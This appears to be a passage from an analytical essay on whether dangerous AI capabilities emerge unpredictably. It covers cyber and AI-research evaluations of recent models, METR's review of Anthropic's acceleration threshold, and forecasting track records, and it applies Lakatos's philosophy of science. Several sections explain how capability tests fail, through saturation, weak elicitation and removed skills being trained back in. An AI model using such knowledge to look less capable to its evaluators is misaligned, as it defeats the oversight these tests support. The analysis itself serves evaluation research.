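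Later models had more safeguards and made smaller gains. In June, Anthropic (2026) released one model in two forms, as Mythos 5 and as Fable 5, a general-use version with safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or outperformed Mythos 5 across its cyber tests. This was Anthropic's strongest result yet, but a much smaller gain than the one in April.

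The Chinese developer Moonshot tried to remove the ability instead. It removed cyber-related material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, but kept general programming material. The model scored 81% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the filtering and other precautions scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports a score of 33% for the previous model.

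Filtering therefore prevented 9.5 points of a 57.5-point rise, or about a sixth. The rest presumably came from the model getting better at programming in general. This agrees with Anthropic's explanation for its own models and suggests that the dangerous skill is hard to separate from the useful one. Moonshot also planned to publish the model's weights, and anyone who has them can try to train the missing material back in, so 81% may understate what an attacker could get from the model.

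Two models are too few to establish whether Moonshot's rise was off trend, and neither report explains how the company graded the tasks. If it counted only complete exploits, steady progress could look like a leap here too. The odds of success rose ninefold in one generation, from about 1:2 to more than 4:1, with the filter on.

### AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends on the pace of progress across many models, so its tests of single models are only indirect evidence of whether the threshold has been reached. Tom's Hardware reports two such tests. In one, models were asked to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. In the other, the success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified programming tasks rose from 26% to 76% in the six months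 to May 2026.

These are very large gains on particular tasks, but research also involves waiting for experiments, choosing what to try and deciding what the results mean. Suppose AI makes half the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole then goes only 1.8 times as fast:

1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 12) ≈ 1.8

Anthropic also asked its staff how much more productive the models made them, but their answers are hard to interpret. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, considers it very unlikely that the models were as useful as having every employee work four times as fast. By October, staff using the best internal model put their own gain at about 12 times on average, double what they had said a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR regarded these polls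 as very weak evidence. It had already criticised Anthropic's use of a survey in the February 2026 risk report, where the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one (METR, 2026). METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance that research would speed up a lot before AI could do all of it.

METR then studied the speed of progress at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined the company's internal data, including benchmark scores for three unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 people. They found that Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes their broader judgement that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

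They were confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Infobae reports their best guess was that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI, mostly to assist human researchers. They called this number very uncertain, and Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking it. Sam McCandlish, who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged this drawback but defended the redactions in a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces.

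The philosopher Toby Ord reads the index differently. His objection, as explained by Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, is that Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run, and such runs tend to bring a one-off gain. If the trend line includes a step at that point, progress since October 2025 has been only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Epoch AI had found a similar ambiguity when reasoning models arrived, since a step and a steeper slope are hard to tell apart until several more models have come out. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one step and no lasting change in speed, but that the results from the three unreleased models make this harder to maintain.

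METR also acknowledged that progress during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers work that is easy to check. Rodriguez adds that Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when compared with rival companies' models, which might mean Anthropic was partly catching up. The index could also understate the acceleration. METR observed that scores on maths benchmarks had not begun rising much faster, even though models had begun solving famous open problems. I think a real acceleration is likely, but this evidence can't establish an exact doubling.

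Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, which falls within the confidence interval. Its August 2026 risk report said that progress was faster "by less than a factor of 2". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's later findings that it had been. Cotra was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted study.

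On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, says that the model itself had not met it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. But readers cannot judge the expectation, because the filing does not give the size or date of the acceleration Anthropic foresees.

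Zinner also compared successive versions of the filing. In October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and in November it added that this had already happened. The method causes part of the delay. Anthropic's index rose by about 16 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so 1.9 times that rate would be about 30 points a year. Three months after such a change, the old and new trends are only 3.5 points apart. Two ordinary releases can easily differ by that much, so the company works at the new speed for months before the change is clear.

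A late discovery matters because faster research could bring the sudden emergence of extreme capabilities, a worry METR raises at the start of its report, in a passage that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. The emergence would be sudden in calendar time, which Shah and colleagues' continuity assumption allows. Suppose a dangerous ability is two years away at the old rate of progress. At 1.9 times that rate, it would arrive in less than 13 months. If the rate doubled again after six months, it would arrive in a little over nine, and the people testing for it would have less than half the time they had planned on.

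### Saturation and weak elicitation

A test saturates when models score so near the top that a better model can't score visibly higher. Developers chose many of their tests to support arguments that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, and passing such a test doesn't show that a model is dangerous. The results are therefore clear while models are weak but become inconclusive at about the point where a decision is due.

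Saturation affected the written biology tests first, and then the AI research tests. In late 2025 wunan, a LessWrong user, passed on a complaint that an Anthropic system card described all of the company's AI research tests as close to saturation and gave very little other evidence against imminent acceleration. Benzinga (2026) reported that by August 2026 Anthropic had less confidence in its conclusion for this reason. Open-ended scores avoid the problem for longer. The training-code test has no maximum score, so it could record the rise from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speedup, whereas a pass/fail test with a threshold of tripling the speed would have saturated in May 2025.

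Saturation can also make gradual progress look like a sudden jump. If evaluators replace a saturated test with a much harder one and the next model does well on it, the ability seems new, although it may have been growing all along at levels above what the old test could measure and below what the new one can.

Weak elicitation has a similar effect. On AISI's simulated network, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with a larger budget. If AISI had tested Opus 4.6 in February with the small budget and Mythos Preview in April with the large one, its recorded scores would have risen from 9.8 to 22, with about half the increase due to the budget. AISI's researchers found that performance kept improving up to 100 million tokens, so even the higher scores are probably below what a patient attacker could get.

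The remedy is to rerun the old model with the new method. AISI compared the two models at the larger token budget, so token limits don't explain the change in April, though better methods might explain some of it. The security company AISLE gave small open models the relevant piece of code for a flaw that Anthropic had publicised, and all eight models it tried spotted the flaw. That is easier than searching a whole program, and spotting a flaw doesn't show that a model can exploit it. Still, the result suggests that part of what looked new in April was already available in older models to anyone who divided the work up well.

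## What forecasters expected and what happened

How surprising a result seems also depends on what people expected. Researchers can measure this surprise by comparing dated forecasts with what happened, without taking a position on metric choice. Forecasters can misjudge when models will do well on an existing test, fail to consider an ability at all, or repeatedly err in the same direction.

A repeated error is the easiest to fix. Someone whose forecasts always come out 10 points too low can add 10 points next time. Someone who is 10 points too low half the time and 10 points too high the other half has the same average miss, but no such remedy. In statistics the two parts add up:

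mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the average error, and variance measures how widely the errors scatter around it. High variance is better evidence than large bias that abilities are hard to predict, though it may only mean that the forecaster used a poor method.

### Benchmark scores in 2025

Starting in late 2024, the AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast how far AI would get by the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results.

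Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, forecast two of the same scores with a formula. They started from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one, which gives each model a rating. The best models' ratings had risen in nearly a straight line over time, so they fitted

rating = c · date + d

score = σ(e · rating + f)

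where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and the other letters are fitted constants. In tests on older models, forecasts made this way typically missed by about 9.5 points. Pimpale and colleagues warned that the method ignored the extra computation reasoning models use, and so might be too cautious.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Survey median | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
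| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% | 40% | | 40.7% |

The formula did slightly better than the crowd on both benchmarks, but both sets of forecasts were too high on software repair and too low on hacking, the more dangerous skill. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores, so they were partly forecasting what companies would publish.

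Across the four benchmarks, the survey medians were 6.6 points too low on average, and their root-mean-square error was 12.3 points. Correcting for the bias would have reduced that error only to 10.5 points, so most of the error in this survey was scatter, though four results are very few.

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. About two thirds of the respondents answered after OpenAI announced o3, according to figures in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, and o3 had raised the score from 2% to 24%.

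The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "High" during 2025. The median answer was a 30% chance, and OpenAI did raise it. Events with a 30% chance happen quite often, so this alone is a small error. In explaining their forecasts, many people argued, apparently correctly, that models would not devise truly novel threats. But they did not expect models to give meaningful help to people with basic training, which was the other way to qualify for a "High" rating.

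### Opposite errors in biology

Specialists were much further off on timing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting lab work. Most expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

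The institute then recorded an error in the other direction, with forecasters overestimating how many novices would succeed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 77 people to predict the results of the trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with and without language models. The median forecast was that 27% of those with models would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. For novices with just the internet, the forecast was 12% and the result was 6.6%.

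Virologists were the least accurate, with forecasts of 40% and 30%. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, were the most accurate, with 16% and 8%. The groups were small, so the differences between them are uncertain. Forecasters also overestimated how well novices would do without AI, so part of the error had nothing to do with AI.

Experts underestimated AI on the virology test, but this bias did not carry over from written answers to lab work. Anyone who had raised their forecast for the lab trial to correct for it would have been even further off.

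The two studies also suggest that people do not always revise their forecasts as they say they will. In the first, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI had matched them by the time of the second study, but the median forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the trial results came out. The second study had different participants and a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, so the comparison is rough.

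### Mathematics and abilities nobody asked about

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. After some of the questions came due, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level by then. On three other AI benchmarks, both groups had also given the actual outcome less than a 50% chance.

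Forecasts about original mathematics were worse. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in which the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights.

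This comes close to missing a whole kind of ability, but it is still formally a timing error because a survey had asked about the ability. Forecasting records can hardly include abilities that nobody thought to ask about, so they understate how often people overlook an ability completely. This seriously limits their use for judging the risk from untested abilities.

### Following the old trend for too long

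Todd's own benchmark forecasts were also too low, although he was more optimistic than most of the forecasting panel he joined in August 2025. He estimated then that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025.

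He blames two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and because he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also overlooked that a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size on a logarithmic scale as a rise from 10% to 20%, so he expected a rise more like 10% to 12%.

The second mistake is an example of the problem Schaeffer and colleagues described in 2023, in which steady progress barely changes very low scores. A forecaster who took their critique of metrics seriously would have predicted faster progress and could have been more accurate. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

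Other panellists made the first mistake as late as spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their forecasts for the longest task, as measured by METR, that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. That implies a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original trend. Doubling every four months would have given 6.4 hours, close to the six that Todd predicted. METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

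This looks like a consistent bias with an identifiable cause, so forecasters could correct for it. But the right correction was less clear at the time than in hindsight, because the faster trend could have ended.

The METR researcher Cotra corrected herself much sooner. On 14 January 2026 she published forecasts for the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The longest 50% time horizon was then 4 hours 49 minutes, and her median forecast for year-end was 24 hours, with a range from 15 to about 40. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Counted in doublings, this was more than half the growth she had expected for the year.

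In another Planned Obsolescence post (2026), Cotra said her forecast already felt much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours. The 12-hour figure had an enormous margin of error, so she also considered that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. METR later had difficulty measuring such long horizons, so nobody may be able to score either forecast properly.

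Cotra's forecasts erred in both directions, with no steady bias she could have corrected. She came third in the AI Digest survey, and her 2025 forecasts had been too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Lowering her January 2026 time-horizon forecast to adjust for that record would have made it even less accurate.

In January she also forecast the Epoch Capabilities Index by extending its trend of 15.5 points a year from 154, which would give about 163 by mid-August. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, put the current value at 161. Her forecast for this broad average was therefore roughly right, while her forecast for software tasks, made the same day, was far too low.

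### When forecasters expected too much

The AI Futures Project's scenario, published in April 2025, showed AI progressing faster than it did. In the scenario, software repair scores reached 85% by mid-2025, when the best model actually scored 74.5%. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that overall progress on measurable predictions was about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August 2026, the group had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%.

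One of the group's projections looks accurate or too fast depending on which curve is used. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in a graph the group had published, which contained an error.

GPT-4.5 is the best-known case of a model falling short of expectations. OpenAI released it in February 2025 after a very large pretraining run, and Transformer reported that many people found it disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI believed that OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, said in Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) that the reasoning model o1 was better than GPT-4.5 on most problems.

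Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* treats the model as evidence that scaling was continuing, despite the disappointment that met its release. GPT-4.5 scored clearly above GPT-4o on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Much of the disappointment probably came from comparing it with reasoning models, which had improved faster at lower cost. The reaction to GPT-4.5 shows that people can expect too much from scale, but nobody can say how wrong they were without a dated, numerical forecast.

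### The surprises people remember

A list of famous surprises would make forecasters look bad even if they were perfectly calibrated. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance to each of 40 unrelated events. The chance that at least one happens is

1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 87%

People will remember the event that happened and forget the 38 or 39 that did not, so a fair assessment needs the whole list of forecasts, fixed in advance. The State of AI Report, an annual review, publishes such a list. By its own grading, 33 of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong.

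The 2022 tournament is less prone to selection effects because its organisers wrote the questions before anyone knew the answers, and selection does not explain away its results on AI. So far, 38 of the 172 questions have come due. Superforecasters had given the four AI outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The four are not independent, since faster AI progress in general would affect them all, but together they are fairly strong evidence that people underestimated AI.

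They overestimated progress in carbon removal, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The rule had an advantage because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not occur.

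Todd's FrontierMath miss also looks less dramatic alongside his other forecasts. For three of the five formal forecasts he scores, the result fell within his stated range. The other two, including FrontierMath, were much too low.

The choice of questions can also make progress look more surprising than it is. In August, Cotra scored ten of her other January forecasts in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). She noted that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Overall, she found that progress was 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but uneven. Several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the Mathematical Olympiad, though she knew of none that had organised a wedding.

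## Was the restatement progressive or ad hoc?

After April 2023, many safety researchers stopped arguing that abilities jump with scale and gave other reasons why a new model might surprise its developer. Later predictions can help show whether this change was an improvement, as they do when a forecaster changes method after a miss. People should change their claims when the evidence changes, but they can also reword a claim until no evidence could count against it. Philosophers of science have worked on how to tell the difference.

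### Popper, Lakatos and Duhem

Karl Popper wanted scientists to state in advance which observation would make them give up a theory. He objected to ad hoc rescues, which save a theory from a failed prediction without adding anything testable. His colleague Imre Lakatos replied in a 1973 radio talk, *Science and Pseudoscience*, that good scientists do not drop a theory whenever a fact contradicts it. Newton's theory could not properly explain the moon's motion when he published it, but physicists were right to keep it.

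Lakatos judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme has a hard core of claims that its supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, Newtonians kept the laws of motion and looked for an unseen planet pulling on it. Such an adjustment is progressive if it predicts new facts and observers confirm some of them. Halley used Newton's theory to predict a comet's return, and it came back on schedule after both men had died. Lakatos wrote that in a degenerating programme "theories are fabricated only in order to accommodate known facts".

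*The methodology of scientific research programmes* (Lakatos, 1978) distinguishes three kinds of ad hoc revision: those that predict nothing new, those whose new predictions all fail, and those that make successful predictions but are pieced together without a guiding idea.

A reader can check at once whether a revision makes new predictions, but confirming them may take much longer. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) explains that Lakatos required every revision to add content but set no deadline for confirming it. In 1815, for example, the physician William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of pure elements are whole numbers. Measurements contradicted him for decades, until physicists found that an element can contain atoms of different weights that chemists cannot separate. By that standard, too little time has passed since 2023 to condemn anyone's programme.

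The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a failed prediction does not show which assumption was wrong. Lakatos gives the example of a thread that should break under more than one pound but holds a two-pound weight. The law about threads may be false, but the thread may also have been stronger because it was damp, the scales may have been faulty, or a hidden magnet may have held the weight up.

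### What the critique refuted

Duhem's point applies to GPT-3's arithmetic because the jump in scores was evidence of a jump in ability only under certain assumptions about the metric, the number of test questions and the spacing of model sizes. The 2023 critique challenged all three. It gave good reason to reject the inference from a sudden change in score to a sudden change in the model, but only for GPT-3's arithmetic and a few BIG-Bench tasks. The exact-match scores still jumped, and researchers have found other abrupt changes in measures that don't use all-or-nothing scoring.

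The critique contained no forecasts of new models, so evidence against unpredictability came only later, from the experiments on school maths and multiple-choice exams. Shah and colleagues cite further evidence from Ruan and colleagues (2024), who accurately predicted abilities that the 2022 paper had called emergent. Ruan and colleagues also found that something like general competence rises smoothly over five orders of magnitude of computation and across many model families.

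Forecaster surprise is a matter of record, and no choice of metric can change what people predicted.

Believers in sudden change can also invoke Duhem's point. If a model's edit distance improves smoothly, its ability may have improved smoothly, or edit distance may be too crude to show the moment when the model learned to carry digits. Researchers would have to examine the model's internals to find out which.

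### Whether sudden jumps belonged to the hard core

Supporters of dangerous-capability testing never published a list of core claims they would refuse to give up. Someone could reconstruct the list from the claims they kept: general-purpose models may be able to help cause severe harm, developers may not know this until they check, and tests of the model itself are evidence of whether it can. But this reconstruction defines the core as whatever survived, so using it to show that the core survived would be circular.

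The earliest arguments for testing are a fairer guide to whether the restatement was ad hoc. OpenAI's reason for ARC's test of GPT-4 did not require sudden jumps in capability, and neither did the case made by Shevlane and colleagues. For them, sudden jumps were at most part of the protective belt. Unpredictability was closer to the core, especially for Ganguli and colleagues, who made it their main subject in 2022. Anderljung and colleagues put sudden improvement near the centre of their case for regulation, so the critique weakened their argument more.

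Lakatos's scheme also applies only in part, because he was judging theories and a test is not a theory. Doctors who change their minds about how quickly an infection spreads may change how often they test for it, but the blood test still shows who is infected. The question of progress therefore applies to the claims about AI abilities that people used to explain why testing was necessary.

### Scoring the restatements

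The table shows what result would count against each restatement, whether it predicted anything new, and whether that prediction came true.

| Claim | What would count against it | New prediction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the smooth measure only after seeing a jump (Wei; Anwar and colleagues; Shah and colleagues) | A measure chosen beforehand that forecasts the score people care about | None | Such measures have worked for school maths and exams; no published forecast covers a dangerous task |
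| An ability can look sudden because it combines several improving skills (Anwar and colleagues) | Complete success with no earlier improvement in the parts | Partial scores rise while complete success is still at zero | Confirmed on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network |
| Cheap techniques will keep improving trained models (Davidson and colleagues) | A long period without large gains of this kind | More gains without more pretraining | Confirmed by reasoning models |
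| Testers will miss some routes to harm (Clymer and colleagues) | Practically nothing | None in particular | Testers have missed some, as anyone would expect |
| General ability will not leap relative to computation, data and research effort (Shah and colleagues) | A leap from incapable to reliable across many tasks | No such leap | No clear case, though "research effort" is hard to measure |
| Unnamed abilities will appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 (OpenAI) | Almost nothing | Some transformative ability | OpenAI has not reported a model at that level |

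The claim about combined skills has more support than its modest wording suggests. On the simulated network, the average number of completed steps rose for 18 months before Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole intrusion. But the metric critique uses the same arithmetic, so both sides can cite this result as support. The result is also evidence against unpredictability, since anyone who tracked the steps could see the danger approaching, even though the last increase was faster than the trend.

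The claim about techniques applied after training is the strongest case for calling the restatement progressive. Davidson and colleagues predicted in December 2023 that gains from these techniques would continue, and one technique in their review looks in hindsight like a forerunner of reasoning models. A language model wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a computer checked the solutions, and researchers trained the model further on the correct ones. This used about 0.04% as much computation as the original training, yet it improved a small model's programming more than a 22-fold increase in training computation would have. Davidson and colleagues noted that the need for automatic checking limited the technique to programming.

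Nine months later OpenAI previewed o1. According to Shah and colleagues, it ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and among the top 500 US students on a qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Its pretraining loss was no lower than GPT-4o's, and the later speed-up in capabilities also appeared mainly on tasks a computer can check.

A sceptic could reply that this was hardly a new fact. Lakatos gave no credit to someone who sees one white swan and predicts that the next will also be white. Davidson and colleagues had collected more than a dozen techniques and predicted that more would follow. They did not say when a large gain would come or how large it would be, and did not single out automatic checking as the way to get it.

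That objection is fair but incomplete, because Lakatos also counted a fact as new if a rival theory made it improbable. The natural rival in 2023 was the view that better models come mainly from larger pretraining runs. On that view, GPT-4.5 should have clearly outperformed o1 and o3, but it scored below both on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The claim about later techniques therefore deserves moderate credit as a successful prediction.

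This credit does not extend to the older claim that abilities jump with scale. Lakatos warned that anyone can make a theory look progressive by adding an unrelated hypothesis to it. If a theory claims both that abilities jump with scale and that cheap techniques improve trained models, o1 confirms only the second claim. Safety researchers did not invent that claim to rescue the theory, since Shevlane and colleagues had already given improvement after training as a reason for testing.

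Companies did not act on the confirmation. Davidson and colleagues had suggested starting protections below the level of ability thought to be hazardous, which would leave a safety buffer for techniques not yet invented. Anthropic stopped specifying a number for its own buffer in October 2024, a month after OpenAI had shown how large the gain from a new technique could be.

### A prediction that forbids very little

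In the most recent and weakest restatement, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI expects new abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't name them. If nobody notices a new ability at that level, he could say that nobody ran the right test. Finding one would be only weak evidence for his view, because AI companies now report remarkable new abilities every few months.

The appearance of a transformative ability would be weak evidence for Pachocki's claim about loss. Suppose some ability worth calling transformative has a 95% chance of appearing in that period even if he is wrong, and is certain to appear if he is right. A reader who started at even odds that he is right should then move only to 51% when one appears. If he had named an ability that was also certain to appear if he was right but had only a 10% chance of appearing if he was wrong, the same reader should move to 91%.

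An older example of this kind of claim, which Lakatos quotes from Popper, is that some substance can turn base metals into gold. No one could refute it because there was always another substance to try, but Popper added that the idea had still influenced the development of science. Pachocki's warning may be similarly useful if it persuades developers to search widely for new abilities, but it is not evidence that abilities emerge unpredictably.

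Two other claims in OpenAI's essay are easier to test. Pachocki writes that surprising abilities come mainly from better pretraining. This fits poorly with o1, which improved through later training. He describes later training as drawing out abilities that GPT-4 already had. That may be true, but if every gain from later training is explained this way, no such gain could count against his claim about pretraining.

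Pachocki also expects the main ways of auditing models to get worse as loss falls. A developer could test this by giving base models with losses of 0.76 and 0.69 the same later training, then auditing both. If the lower-loss model were no harder to audit, he would be wrong about something that matters a great deal for safety.

### Narrower claims and possible refutations

When forecasts started to work for school maths, people who doubted forecasting could still say, correctly, that nobody had successfully forecast performance on a dangerous task. This claim is much narrower than the original. Lakatos discusses a similar retreat, in which a physicist says that all bodies obey Newton's laws except seventeen anomalous ones. Lakatos was willing to tolerate such exceptions as long as scientists treated them as problems to solve.

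The exception for dangerous tasks has some independent support, because small models may never succeed at these tasks and a safe set of worked solutions may not exist. But both problems are less severe for intrusion into a simulated network, since leading models have completed it and evaluators can study the successful attempts. Researchers could try van Adrichem and colleagues' method of giving hints on that task, and publish a forecast before testing the stronger model. Until someone does this, the claim that performance on dangerous tasks is unpredictable remains untested, and people should not present it as a finding.

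Shah and colleagues took a greater risk of being wrong, because their assumption of approximate continuity rules out particular events. The counterargument they find most convincing is that a model might reach some level of coherent reasoning that unlocks many abilities at once. Step-by-step prompting already behaves a little like this, since it beats ordinary prompting only in models above a certain size.

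Mythos Preview was a serious test of the continuity assumption. The assumption survived, because the model completed the simulated intrusion in only three of ten attempts and its general ability was close to the public trend. But Shah and colleagues' reassurance that a model's other weaknesses would limit the harm from a narrow jump looks weaker, because Mythos Preview had enough other skills to complete the whole intrusion.

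### The critics' move from "predictable" to "elusive"

The 2023 critique did well on all three questions. It ruled out genuinely sudden abilities that appear only under certain metrics, predicted how GPT-3's scores would change under other scoring rules, and got those predictions right. Du and colleagues' finding that exam performance stayed flat and then improved even under continuous metrics fits the critique less well.

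A year after the critique, Schaeffer and colleagues called forecasts of specific abilities "elusive" and described earlier work as showing that metrics such as the Brier score can "hide emergent behavior at times". This is odd, because three of them had used that metric to argue that emergent behaviour was a mirage. It may only be loose wording, but it shows that they had become much less confident about what a smooth curve proves.

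The new paper made claims that other researchers could check, so the change was more than a rewording. Using three measures of correlation and four ways of summarising them, Schaeffer and colleagues found that scoring weakened the link between performance and training computation in the same way on most benchmarks and in most model families. They also claimed that accurate forecasts require modelling how probability moves among the wrong answers.

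That last claim now looks too strong for whole-benchmark averages, since Krajewski and colleagues' short-range forecasts did well without such a model. But the critics' claim was specific enough to be shown partly wrong, which is better than a position that fits every result.

The forecasts by van Adrichem and colleagues are the best new evidence for the critics' idea that a flat score can conceal steady improvement. But one version of the idea is compatible with any result. For any rising series of scores, such as 1%, 2%, 3% and 80%, someone can invent a scale that puts the points on a straight line, so finding a measure that makes an ability look smooth is not a discovery. A researcher has to choose the measure first and then predict a result that could come out differently.

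### The best case on each side

Defenders of the restatement can say that safety researchers learned from the critique. Shah and colleagues accepted much of it in print and committed to a continuity assumption that could prove false. Other researchers put more weight on improvement after training, which had never depended on sudden jumps, and a large example appeared within a year. The claim about combined skills then held up in a test of a dangerous ability. A research community that drops a doubtful claim and makes successful predictions with its other claims roughly meets Lakatos's standard for progress.

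The best case that the restatement was ad hoc is that its practical conclusion, that developers should test their models, never changed. Developers must test if abilities jump, because they cannot see the jump coming, but testing is also worthwhile if abilities rise smoothly, because the results stay informative for months. A successful forecast doesn't remove the need for tests, since dangerous tasks may be different, and neither does a model failing a test, since somebody may improve it later. Anthropic cited unpredictable abilities in May 2024 and smooth improvement that October, each time to support what it was doing. Lakatos made a similar complaint about Marxists, who he said explained every failed prediction by adding assumptions after the event.

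The charge that the restatement was ad hoc is largely right about the general claim that abilities are unpredictable. In 2022 that claim covered ordinary tasks such as arithmetic, but it has since narrowed towards tasks that nobody has seriously tried to forecast. The charge is much weaker against the claims about later techniques and combined skills, which predicted things that happened. Nor does it undermine testing itself, because a precaution can be sensible under several theories. But anyone who would recommend the same tests whether or not abilities were predictable should stop giving unpredictability as the main reason for them.

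Lakatos thought that supporters of a degenerating programme could honestly keep working on it as long as they kept the public record of its successes and failures. Companies make that record harder to keep when they withhold the evidence behind their safety judgements, as Anthropic did with much of what METR found most informative in October 2026.

### Why the methods stayed

The philosopher of science Larry Laudan argued in *Science and Values* (1984) that scientists can change their theories, methods and aims separately. They may therefore keep using a method after abandoning the theory that first led them to adopt it. Ian Hacking argued in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) that experiments are partly independent of theory. People used microscopes successfully long before the 1870s, when Ernst Abbe explained how they form images.

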